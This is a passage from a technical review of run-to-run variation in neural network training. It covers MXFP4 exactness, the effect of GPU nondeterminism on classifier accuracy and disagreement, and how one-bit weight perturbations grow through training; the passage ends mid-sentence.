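With MXFP4 inputs, most sums in a matrix multiplication come out the same in any order. Every FP4 value is a whole number of halves, at most 12 halves in magnitude, so the product of two is a whole number of quarters, at most 144 quarters in magnitude. If all blocks have the same scale, 4,096 such products total at most 589,824 quarters. FP32 represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so none of the additions rounds. With BF16 inputs, FP32 addition is guaranteed to be exact for only 258 products, even if all the inputs have the same exponent.

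Differences in scale use up some of this room, because the unit has to be small enough for the block with the smallest scale. Rhyner and colleagues write the inputs as whole numbers $a_k$ and $b_k$, each in the smallest unit its row needs. Apart from limits on very large and very small units, the sum is exact in every order if

$$\sum_k |a_k b_k| < 2^{24}$$

The condition uses absolute values because a large partial sum may be rounded before later terms cancel it. In 200 steps of training Qwen3-8B-Base on educational web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs needed no more than the 24 bits of precision that FP32 provides.

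The argument assumes that the tensor cores keep 24 bits, which NVIDIA does not promise for every chip. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) describes a bitwise check on a B200 that found sums of FP8 products to be correct up to $2^{24}$. The H100's native FP8 circuits would fail such a check because they keep only 13 bits.

Despite these exact sums, when Rhyner and colleagues went from two GPUs to four, 18 times as many of the model's predictions changed in MXFP4 as in BF16. One reason may be that 0.8% of outputs is still about 134,000 in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. GPUs may also round their exact partial sums before combining them, which would make the total depend on how they split the work. Other operations, such as normalization, still round in the usual way.

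Any resulting difference then passes through the conversion to FP4 before the next multiplication. There are 64 BF16 numbers for every FP4 number of similar size, so a difference of one BF16 step usually disappears, but about one time in 64 it grows 64-fold. By the earlier calculation, this makes its typical effect on the next sum about 8 times as large as in a BF16 model, which would pass the difference on unchanged. Changes of scale add to the effect. The experiment does not show how much each of these causes contributed.

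### Training comparisons across formats

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare how quickly training runs with the same seed diverge in different formats. Rhyner and colleagues come closest by comparing BF16 and MXFP4, but they cover only one model, one dataset and one change of layout, which is too little to establish how divergence depends on the number of significand bits.

*Relax* (2026) compares FP16 and BF16 in reinforcement learning with Qwen3-4B. One program generated text and another updated the weights, and the log-probabilities they computed for the same tokens differed on average by 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. The ratio, 7.7, is again close to 8. The FP16 run improved faster at first, but the final rewards were similar. The experiment compared two programs within a run, so it is only indirect evidence about differences between repeated runs.

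Training in a more precise format may not keep the finished models similar. Narang and colleagues trained a translation model three times in FP32 with the same settings and saw noticeable differences in accuracy, although some of the variation may have come from different seeds.

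## How different the finished models are

Two image classifiers that start from the same seed usually end with almost the same accuracy, but in one experiment, two such classifiers gave different labels to one test image in ten. Accuracy on a small class of images can vary far more between runs than overall accuracy. Most experiments that isolate the effect of hardware and software date from 2019 to 2021 and use small image classifiers, so they are a limited guide to today's language models.

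### One source of randomness at a time

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) used separate seeds for the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the augmentation, which crops and flips images at random. To test one of these sources of randomness on its own, they trained 100 models that differed only in that seed, with cuDNN's nondeterministic kernels switched off. The noise from cuDNN has no seed, so they tested it by fixing all the seeds and switching those kernels on.

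The models were ResNet-14s, image classifiers with 14 layers, and were about 90% accurate. They were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 100 models and the share of test images that two models classified differently, averaged over all pairs.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Disagreement between two models |
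|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The standard deviations are uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02 points, so the experiment doesn't show that any source matters more than another. When Summers and Dinneen tested a single operation, cuDNN's noise changed its output by only 0.003%. After 500 passes through the data, the predictions of models that differed only because of this noise differed about as often as those of models that started from unrelated weights. Changing one initial weight by a single bit had nearly the same effect, with predictions differing 10.6% of the time.

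Two models can have similar accuracy but answer many images differently, because each gets some images right that the other gets wrong. A standard deviation of 0.22 points in accuracy is 22 images out of 10,000, whereas 10.5% disagreement is 1,050 images. Suppose two models each classify 9,000 images correctly. If only the first is right on 450 images, only the second is right on another 450, and they give different wrong answers on 150, they disagree on 1,050 images despite having the same accuracy.

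Summers and Dinneen also averaged the predictions of pairs of models, which would barely improve accuracy if the two models were nearly identical. Averaging raised accuracy by 1.76 percentage points for pairs that differed only because of nondeterminism in cuDNN, and by 1.82 for pairs with different initial weights.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with a small language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Models with different initial weights disagreed on 17.3% of predictions, and models whose initial weights differed by only one bit disagreed on 17.7%. The paper doesn't report the effect of cuDNN noise alone for the language model or for a larger image experiment, so the direct evidence for GPU noise comes from one classifier.

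### Why GPU noise has no fixed share of the variance

In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained a larger classifier, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with a cloud GPU, 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.020 with the same seeds, which is 74% of the 0.027 with different seeds. They conclude that GPU noise outweighs the effect of the seeds.

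This percentage is misleading because standard deviations don't add. If GPU noise and the seeds contributed independently to a run's accuracy, their variances would add:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{GPU}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seeds}}, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{GPU}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}} = 0.739^2 \approx 0.55$$

GPU noise would then account for about 55% of the variance and the seeds for the other 45%. The estimate is also imprecise. With 50 runs in each group and normally distributed accuracies, a 95% confidence interval for GPU noise's share is about 31% to 96%.

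Even the 55% means little if the sources' variances don't add, and in Summers and Dinneen's data they clearly don't. Each source alone produces between 72% and 92% of the variance that all four produce together, so the four shares sum to about 320%. If the variances added, the combined standard deviation would be 0.47 points, but the measured value is 0.26.

For example, suppose a run's accuracy depends on two coin tosses, one for the seed and one for GPU noise. If the coins match, accuracy is 91%, and otherwise it is 89%. Fixing either coin leaves the accuracy just as variable as before, so each source can explain 100% of the variance when the other is fixed. Morin and Willetts would have needed a third group of runs, with different seeds but deterministic kernels, to measure the effect of removing only GPU noise.

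The size of their figures is also odd. The standard deviation of accuracy, 0.020, is 2.0 percentage points, about nine times what Summers and Dinneen measured, yet the loss varied by only 0.003, less than half as much as in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. If the accuracy and loss columns in the published table are swapped, the same-seed standard deviation of accuracy would be 0.30 points, close to other experiments, and the GPU would account for 76% of the variance.

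Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, did include the third group. They trained ten models for each setting (five for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs). On an NVIDIA V100, the standard deviations of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Network and data | Seeds and tooling vary | Only seeds vary | Only tooling varies |
|---|---|---|---|
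| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The share of the variance due to tooling (the GPU and its software), calculated as before, ranges from 12% for the small network to 125% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Much of this spread is probably due to chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Nothing in these results suggests that the share is the same for all networks.

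Disagreement between models is easier to measure, because each pair can be compared on thousands of examples. On ImageNet, two ResNet-50s disagreed on 14.68% of images when only the tooling varied and on 14.89% when only the seeds varied. For most other networks, runs with the same seeds differed somewhat less than runs with different seeds, in both predictions and weights, so the near-equality in Summers and Dinneen's table does not always hold.

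The network's design also affects how much the models differ. When Zhuang and colleagues added batch normalization to the small network, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.30 points. They also trained models on TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors, which are designed to execute operations in a fixed order. They put all 50,000 training images in a single batch and changed only the order of the images between runs. Every update used the same images, so the models would have been identical in exact arithmetic. Their predictions still differed because the order of the images changed the order of the additions.

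### Failed runs and slow runs

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained six image classifiers with 16 runs per setting, first with different seeds and then with one fixed seed. They used 11 combinations of library versions. The table gives the largest accuracy gap between the best and worst of 16 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets, both in percentage points. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

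| Network and data | Different seeds | Same seed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | 10.8 (2.6) | 0.1 (under 0.1) |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 90.4 (38.7) | 1.2 (0.3) |
| ResNet38, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 (0.5) | 2.7 (0.6) |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 2.1 (0.6) | 1.9 (0.5) |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 2.8 (0.8) | 2.9 (0.7) |

For the two small LeNets, fixing the seed removed most of the variation. Four of the 16 LeNet5 runs with different seeds ended below 20% accuracy, which Pham and colleagues attribute to unlucky initial weights. A fixed seed gives every run the same starting weights, so if one run starts well, they all do. For the three larger networks, the gaps between runs were about as large with a fixed seed as without one.

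Rounding may not explain all of the variation between the same-seed runs, because some of them may have used the training images in a different order. Pham and colleagues count parallel data loading as part of the implementation, and it can change that order even when the seed is fixed.

Training time also varied with a fixed seed. The quickest ResNet56 run took 50 minutes to reach its best accuracy on held-out validation images, and the slowest took just over two hours. Mattson and colleagues found in 2019 that MiniGo, a program that learns to play the board game Go, needed considerably different numbers of passes to reach a target quality, even among runs with the same seed.

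### Small classes and groups

Models with similar overall accuracy can differ greatly on a single class. Pham and colleagues' most extreme same-seed example is the "camel" class of CIFAR-100. One WRN-28-10 model recognized 19 of the 21 camels in the test set (90.5%) and another only 8 (38.1%), although their overall accuracies were 80.2% and 77.3%.

The largest standard deviation in accuracy that Pham and colleagues report for a single class in these runs is 16.3 points. Chance can produce large swings with so few images, but even if a model guessed each of 21 images by tossing a coin, the standard deviation would be only 10.9 points. The 16.3 figure is exaggerated because they picked out the most variable of many classes and library versions. Still, it suggests that some runs got worse at a whole class, instead of making unrelated mistakes on separate images.

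Zhuang and colleagues made a similar comparison for every class. The standard deviation of accuracy for the most variable class was up to 4 times the overall figure on CIFAR-10 and up to 23 times on CIFAR-100. Part of this difference comes from the smaller number of images in each class. If mistakes on different images are unrelated and equally variable, the standard deviation for a CIFAR-10 class, which has a tenth of the images, is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the overall one, and for a CIFAR-100 class, which has a hundredth, it is 10 times. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore close to what chance would produce, while the CIFAR-100 result is well above that level, though it is the highest of a hundred estimates from only ten runs each.

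Zhuang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels, and compared men with women and old people with young. When both seeds and tooling varied, the standard deviation of accuracy for old people was up to 3.3 times the overall figure. For men, the rate of wrongly answering "no" varied up to 4.6 times as much as it did overall. Only 0.8% of the training images showed men with a "yes" label, and 2.5% showed old people with one. They conclude that noise mainly affects features that are rare in the training data. Because the seeds varied too, these multiples don't isolate the effect of tooling. Small groups in the test data would also make the rates more variable, even if the models had learned about every group equally well.

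### Whether the variation matters

Pham and colleagues warn that noise can reverse the outcome of a comparison. With a fixed seed, ResNet56 was on average 0.9 points more accurate than ResNet38, but its worst run scored 90.4%, below the 91.4% of ResNet38's best run. A researcher who trained each network once could have picked the wrong one. Few researchers seem to guard against this. Of 225 papers that trained and evaluated neural networks, only about a fifth repeated their runs. Of 901 researchers and practitioners surveyed, 84% did not know, or weren't sure, that results vary when the seed is fixed.

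Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of this variation does not reflect differences in the models' quality. He trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. When he split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage was almost entirely luck with particular images.

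Jordan explains this by treating mistakes on different images as nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one test image correctly and 60.7% another. If the two outcomes are unrelated, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, independent mistakes on $n$ test images give an accuracy variance of

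$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. From the small excess, he estimates that the standard deviation would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of new images of the same kind. For 1,000 models trained on ImageNet, the estimate is 0.034.

Jordan varied the seeds, not the tooling alone, but we can use his theory to check the same-seed experiments too. It assumes that training is *calibrated*, so that if 30% of runs call certain images cats, about 30% of those images really are cats. Suppose there are two classes and a share $q$ of runs choose the first for a given image. Under calibration, the chance of a mistake on such images averages $2q(1-q)$, while the variance of the outcome on each one is $q(1-q)$, exactly half as much. If the models are equally good overall and have an average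 error rate $e$, this gives

$$\text{standard deviation of accuracy} \approx \sqrt{\frac{e}{2n}}$$

With more than two classes, the formula is only a rough guide, and it works best when runs hesitate between two classes for each image. Applied to runs in which only the tooling varied, it gives:

| Network and data | Error rate | Test images | Predicted standard deviation | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
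| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.6% | 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.4% | 50,000 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 8.8% | 2,500 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | about 21% | 2,500 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

The measured values are no higher than predicted, except in the last two rows. Those come from Pham and colleagues, who reported the largest values from many settings, so a slight excess is unsurprising. Much of the spread they found therefore comes from their small test set, and a larger one would have made ResNet56's advantage clearer. The theory also supports the suspicion about Morin and Willetts' table. On 10,000 test images, independent mistakes can't produce a standard deviation above 0.5 points, so a value of 2.0 would require real differences in quality between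 the models.

Jordan's view holds up well for the overall accuracy of fully trained image classifiers, but he found two kinds of exception. When he fine-tuned BERT-large, an early language model, 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation on new examples was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base, so some runs of the larger model really were much worse than others. Models also differed more on images unlike those in their training data. On sketches of the ImageNet classes, the estimated standard deviation was 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary ImageNet photographs.

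Individual predictions remain unstable despite Jordan's results. Calibration implies that two models disagree about as often as each makes mistakes, a result Jordan credits to Jiang and colleagues. Summers and Dinneen's ResNet-14 fits this well, with an error rate of 10.0% and disagreement of 10.5% to 10.7%. On ImageNet, the models disagreed less often than they made mistakes (about 15% against 23%). Someone who relies on a classifier's average accuracy can ignore these disagreements, but they matter when a patient's diagnosis depends on which run produced the model.

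Zhuang and colleagues conclude that deterministic tooling is critical for safety in areas such as health care. With such tooling, a patient would get the same diagnosis every time a hospital repeated the training with the same seed. But the diagnosis would be no more likely to be right, and another seed might still change it. Averaging the predictions of several models makes the result depend less on chance. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, disagreement fell from 10.7% between single models to 6.9% between averages of two models and 2.9% between averages of ten. Averaging one model's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of each image brought disagreement down to about 7% without extra training.

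### Language models

Recent work on language models mostly compares runs with different seeds. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on about 300 billion tokens of English text. The ten runs of each size differ in their initial weights and in how the data was shuffled and packed.

They compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

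$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions to which two models give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose them equally often, $p_e$ is 25%, so two models with a kappa of 0.5 give different answers to 37.5% of the questions. These models are small and often wrong. More capable models might agree more often simply because they get more answers right.

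Average performance was much steadier. On four tests where every model beat random guessing, only two of the 50 runs scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked during training, and they ended with lower scores. Accuracy can therefore be stable across most seeds while an occasional run goes wrong, much as Jordan found with BERT-large.

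Van der Wal and colleagues list several earlier collections, including 25 BERT models, ten runs of GPT-2 across two sizes, and ten runs of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B on 210 billion tokens. The runs in PolyPythias and these earlier collections use different seeds, so they can't show how far two large language models drift apart when only the order of additions differs. Xia and colleagues' fault-free runs of two small language models are closer to such a test, and they ended with almost the same loss. But models with nearly equal loss can still give many different answers, as can image classifiers with equal accuracy. To measure the difference, researchers would have to repeat a full pretraining run with the same seed and data order, then compare the two models' answers question by question.

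## Why training enlarges a last-bit difference

A difference between two runs carries over from one training step to the next, and each step may shrink or enlarge it, depending on the shape of the loss around the current weights. Early in training, the difference can grow so fast that changing one weight by one bit leads to a clearly different model.

### The gap between two runs

Take gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, with learning rate $\eta$. If $L_t$ is the loss on the batch at step $t$, one run follows

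$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L_t(\theta_t)$$

A second run processes the same batches, but its weights are $\theta_t + \delta_t$. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives the new gap:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta\,[\nabla L_t(\theta_t + \delta_t) - \nabla L_t(\theta_t)] \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves the gap unchanged. The Hessian $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and describes how the gradient changes when the weights move. The approximation is accurate while the gap is small.

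The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with its own curvature $h$. One step multiplies the part of the gap along such a direction by $1 - \eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.1, this gives:

| Curvature $h$ | Multiplier | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.1 | Grows by 10% |
| 0 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves |
| 20 | −1 | Changes sign but not size |
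| 25 | −1.5 | Changes sign and grows by 50% |

The gap grows if the curvature is negative or greater than $2/\eta$. Where the curvature is negative, the loss bends downwards, as on a ridge, so two runs on opposite sides move apart. Where it is above $2/\eta$, the valley is so narrow that each step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up the other side. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) derives the same equation and points to the same two causes of growth.

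Even a network with two weights can produce negative curvature. Suppose it multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and is trained to output 1 when its input is 1. Its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Near $a = b = 0$, the curvature is −1 in the direction where both weights increase equally. If one run starts at $a = b = 10^{-9}$ and another at $a = b = -10^{-9}$, a learning rate of 0.1 widens the gap by about 10% per step. Within about 250 steps, the first run is close to $a = b = 1$ and the second to $a = b = -1$, and the gap stops growing because both have reached a minimum. The two networks have very different weights but compute the same function, since $(-1)(-1) = 1$.

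In a real network the curvature changes from step to step, so researchers use an average growth rate. If the gap grows on average by a factor of $e^{\Lambda}$ per step, $\Lambda$ is the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the time a gap of size $\delta$ takes to reach size one:

$$\text{steps} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\Lambda}$$

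At $\Lambda = 0.05$, a gap of $10^{-9}$ takes about 414 steps, and a gap a thousand times smaller takes only 138 more. A more precise number format can therefore delay the divergence of two runs but not prevent it.

Raising the learning rate lowers the threshold $2/\eta$, so the gap between two runs can grow in more directions. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) estimates the gap's growth exponent for simple fully connected networks. At low learning rates, the gap did not grow exponentially from any of the starting weights. At higher rates, it did from virtually all of them, and training was most efficient close to the learning rate at which this happened. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), which describes what appears to be the same experiment, measures efficiency as the number of passes through the data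 needed to reach 90% validation accuracy. In these networks, a learning rate low enough to keep two runs together would have slowed training.

The equation so far describes a single difference that training then enlarges. If the kernels add in a varying order, each step also creates a new rounding difference $r_t$:

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t + r_t$$

The differences from the first few steps have the most time to grow.

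### Adam and gradients near zero

Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, can enlarge a difference within a single step. It divides its running average of the gradient by the square root of its running average of the squared gradient. At the first step, after the usual correction for averages that start at zero, these averages are just $g$ and $g^2$. The update is then

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{g}{|g| + \varepsilon}$$

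where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-8}$. Suppose a weight has a gradient of $10^{-7}$ in one run and $-10^{-7}$ in the other. The fraction is $10^{-7}/(1.1 \times 10^{-7}) \approx 0.909$, so the first run lowers the weight by 0.909 learning rates and the second raises it by the same amount. The weights now differ by about 1.8 learning rates. Plain gradient descent would have moved them apart by only $2 \times 10^{-7}$ learning rates, about nine million times less.

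Rounding can produce such opposite signs. If contributions of about 1 to a weight's gradient nearly cancel in FP32, the rounding error is about as large as the remaining total, so the order of the additions can decide the total's sign.

For larger gradients, Adam shrinks the difference instead. If the gradients are 0.001 and 0.0010002, they again differ by $2 \times 10^{-7}$, but the updates differ by only about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ times the learning rate. Both updates are almost exactly the size of the learning rate, because the first step depends almost entirely on the gradient's sign.

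After the first step, the running averages limit the effect. With common settings, the average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand steps, so a tiny gradient barely moves a weight that recently had larger ones. Weights whose gradients stay near zero remain sensitive. Many training recipes also use *warm-up*, in which the learning rate starts near zero and rises early in training, so 1.8 learning rates is a small distance at first.

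Experiments have given conflicting results on whether Adam makes whole runs less stable. Kwok and colleagues found that their image classifiers were less stable with Adam than with SGD (gradient descent on random batches). Summers and Dinneen tried using Adam to reduce the differences between runs and saw no effect.

### Changing one weight by one bit

Summers and Dinneen tested how small a change can be and still produce a different model. They trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 with deterministic kernels, then trained it again with every seed unchanged. Before the second run, they picked one weight in the first layer at random and moved it to the next representable FP32 number. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. The accuracies then separated quickly:

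| Passes through the data | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of the other | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.74% | 25.56% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 33.45% | 31.12% | 2.33 |
| 3 | 41.27% | 30.85% | 10.42 |

Each pass had about 98 steps, so the accuracy gap exceeded ten points within 300 steps, while the learning rate was still warming up. After 500 passes, the gap had nearly closed, with one model at 90.0% accuracy and the other at 90.12%. Accuracy changes quickly early in training, so two runs can differ widely for a while even if they later reach the same level.

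Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 models, each with a one-bit change to a different random weight. The models' final accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, about as high as for the other sources of randomness. This explains why initial weights, data order and GPU noise had such similar effects on the finished models. Each changes at least one bit early on, and training then produces most of the final difference between models.

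The effect depends on the network. The table compares how often pairs of models disagreed after a one-bit change and after a change to all sources of randomness.

| Network and data | One bit | All sources |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| One convolutional hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| One fully connected hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
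| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 20.6% | 20.7% |

A linear model has no hidden layer, and its loss has no negative curvature. With a suitable learning rate $\eta$, the curvature also stays below $2/\eta$, so no part of the gap between two runs can grow. In the experiment, the linear models stayed almost identical throughout training, and none of their test predictions differed. Adding one hidden layer made the variation in the final loss more than 10,000 times larger.

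The claim that one bit matters as much as everything else does not hold for the convolutional hidden layer or the MNIST network, where changing one bit produced only about half as much disagreement. Jordan repeated the one-bit experiment with his own classifiers and confirmed the main result, but found that it depends on the length of training. In a short run, a tiny difference may not have time to reach its full effect.

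Summers and Dinneen also tried varying the momentum, clipping large gradients, averaging weights over time and training for between 50 and 2,000 passes, but none of these reduced the variation between runs.

### Perturbing one of two copies

Kwok and colleagues studied when a small change matters. Each experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a network for $t$ steps.
2. They made a copy and added a small perturbation to its weights.
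3. They trained both copies to the end with deterministic kernels, the same batches and the same image augmentation.
4. They compared the two finished models.

Without a perturbation, the copies ended exactly identical, so any difference came from the perturbation and its growth.

Their main measure was the *loss barrier*. They moved in a straight line from one model's weights $\theta$ to the other's, $\theta'$, and calculated the loss at 11 points. The barrier is the largest rise above the interpolated loss of the endpoints:

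$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\;\big[L(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')\big]$$

A barrier near zero suggests that both models lie in the same valley of the loss, while a high barrier means a ridge separates them. In the two-weight network, the line from $(1, 1)$ to $(-1, -1)$ passes through $(0, 0)$, where the loss is 0.5. Both ends have a loss of zero, so the barrier is 0.5.

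The main experiments trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, perturbing the weights by 0.01% of their initial size produced a large barrier, and so did changing a single weight. After 125 steps (0.5% of training), the same perturbation had much less effect. In the second half of training, only very large perturbations, about 10% of the weights' initial size, still produced a barrier.

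Warm-up lasted the first 500 steps, so sensitivity was already falling while the learning rate was still rising. A higher learning rate should make overshooting more likely, so a change in the curvature around the weights probably caused the fall. Kwok and colleagues also attribute the early sensitivity mainly to the state of the network. At the start, they found high barriers whether the perturbation pointed in a random direction or along the gradient of a random batch. Later in training, perturbations along the gradient were more disruptive.

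High barriers don't prove that the models behave differently, as the two-weight network shows. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, also changes the weights without changing the function. Kwok and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that reorders one model's units to match the other's as closely as possible. The barriers remained, although a better algorithm might have lowered them. Pairs of models with higher barriers between them also had less similar outputs in their last hidden block. So the perturbations seem to have changed what the networks computed, as well as how their weights were arranged.

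### Warm-up, width and depth

Kwok and colleagues lowered the barriers by extending warm-up from 2% to 20% of training, and also by replacing the ResNet-20 with a ResNet-8 that had twice as many channels per layer. Combining the two changes lowered the barriers more than either did alone, but perturbations at the very start of training still produced them.

The ResNet-8 was both wider and shallower, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. Summers and Dinneen varied width alone, from one eighth of the usual number of channels to eight times as many. Disagreement after a one-bit change fell from 38.0% in the narrowest network to 3.8% in the widest. The wider networks were also more accurate, which by itself reduces disagreement. But the one-bit change still caused about as much disagreement as all sources of randomness combined, which produced 40.8% in the narrowest network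 and 3.8% in the widest.

Depth had no simple effect either. Adding a hidden layer to a network with none made training unstable. But in Summers and Dinneen's ResNets, disagreement after a one-bit change fell from 19.8% with six layers to 4.7% with 18. The larger networks were again more accurate.

Kwok and colleagues contradict themselves on the effects of batch size and weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step). They report in their main text that larger batches made training more stable and weight decay made it less stable, but they report the opposite for both in an appendix.

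### Weight distance does not grow exponentially throughout

Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the two sets of weights nor the barriers grew exponentially throughout training. The distance would have done so if the linear equation had held the whole time with a constant growth rate. Perturbations of different sizes produced nearly identical curves.

Under pure exponential growth, a perturbation a thousand times larger would leave a gap a thousand times larger at every later step. Since the curves match, the small perturbations must have caught up early. Kwok and colleagues leave the cause open, but the gap probably grows exponentially for a short time, then more slowly once it is too large for the linear approximation. In the two-weight network, exponential growth also stops once the runs approach their minima.

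The approximation can therefore explain how a last-bit difference becomes visible, but it can't predict how far apart the finished models will be. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* gives direct evidence for the first stage in fully connected networks, where the gap went through an exponential phase.

### Pre-trained models

Fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights, so it should be less sensitive than training from scratch, and Kwok and colleagues found that it was for image classifiers. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, perturbed it at the start of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and found no measurable barrier for perturbations of up to 1% of the size of the initial weights. When they fine-tuned from a checkpoint taken very early in pre-training, the barriers were closer to those of ordinary training.

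The weights still moved far apart. In the runs from the fully pre-trained network, a perturbation of 0.001% led to a final distance of 39.4. A perturbation of 1%, a thousand times larger, led to 40.4, so the smaller one must have grown nearly a thousand times as much. Even after 10% of fine-tuning, the smallest perturbation led to a distance of 38.0. Two models can lie in the same valley and be far apart, so a barrier of zero does not mean that a small difference stayed small.

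More pre-training sometimes raised the barriers in language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several language tasks, starting from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the tasks, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on mathematics problems, starting from different stages of pre-training. They suggest that a model can fit its pre-training data so closely that it becomes brittle when trained on other data. In all these models, perturbations at the start of fine-tuning had larger effects than later ones.

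### When training is sensitive

Summers and Dinneen found that training remained sensitive to randomness well after the start, whereas in Kwok and colleagues' experiments much of the sensitivity disappeared within the first 0.5% of training. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models identically for a number of passes, then let one source of randomness vary until the end. When they introduced the randomness after 50 of the 500 passes, the models' final accuracy varied almost as much as when it was there from the beginning. With later starting points, the variation declined only gradually.

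The two teams measured different things, which could explain the disagreement. Models in the same loss valley can still make different mistakes, so their accuracy can vary. Kwok and colleagues note that models with no barrier between them can perform differently on individual examples, and the layers they compared still gave somewhat different outputs. The barrier can therefore fall while the models' predictions still differ.

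In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) also perturbed one of two otherwise identical image classifiers, by about $10^{-7}$, but measured both the loss barrier and how often the predictions disagreed. Both were high for early perturbations and much lower for later ones. The change came at about step 2,500 for a VGG-16 and between steps 100 and 500 for a ResNet-20. The choice of measure therefore can't be the whole explanation, because a single perturbation also causes much less disagreement after the early part of training.

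The experiments also differed in how long the disturbance lasted. Kwok et al. and Zhou et al. changed the weights once and then trained both copies on the same batches, while Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness going throughout training. Runs with different data orders process different batches at every step, so they would drift apart even if training did not enlarge small differences. Kwok et al. compared the two approaches directly and found that a single perturbation the size of one step's random variation produced lower barriers than randomness that continued from the same point.

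Even with continuing randomness, though, barriers disappear early. Kwok and colleagues cite two 2020 papers, by teams led by Frankle and by Fort, in which different batches no longer produced barriers after the first few passes. The evidence then fits together as follows:

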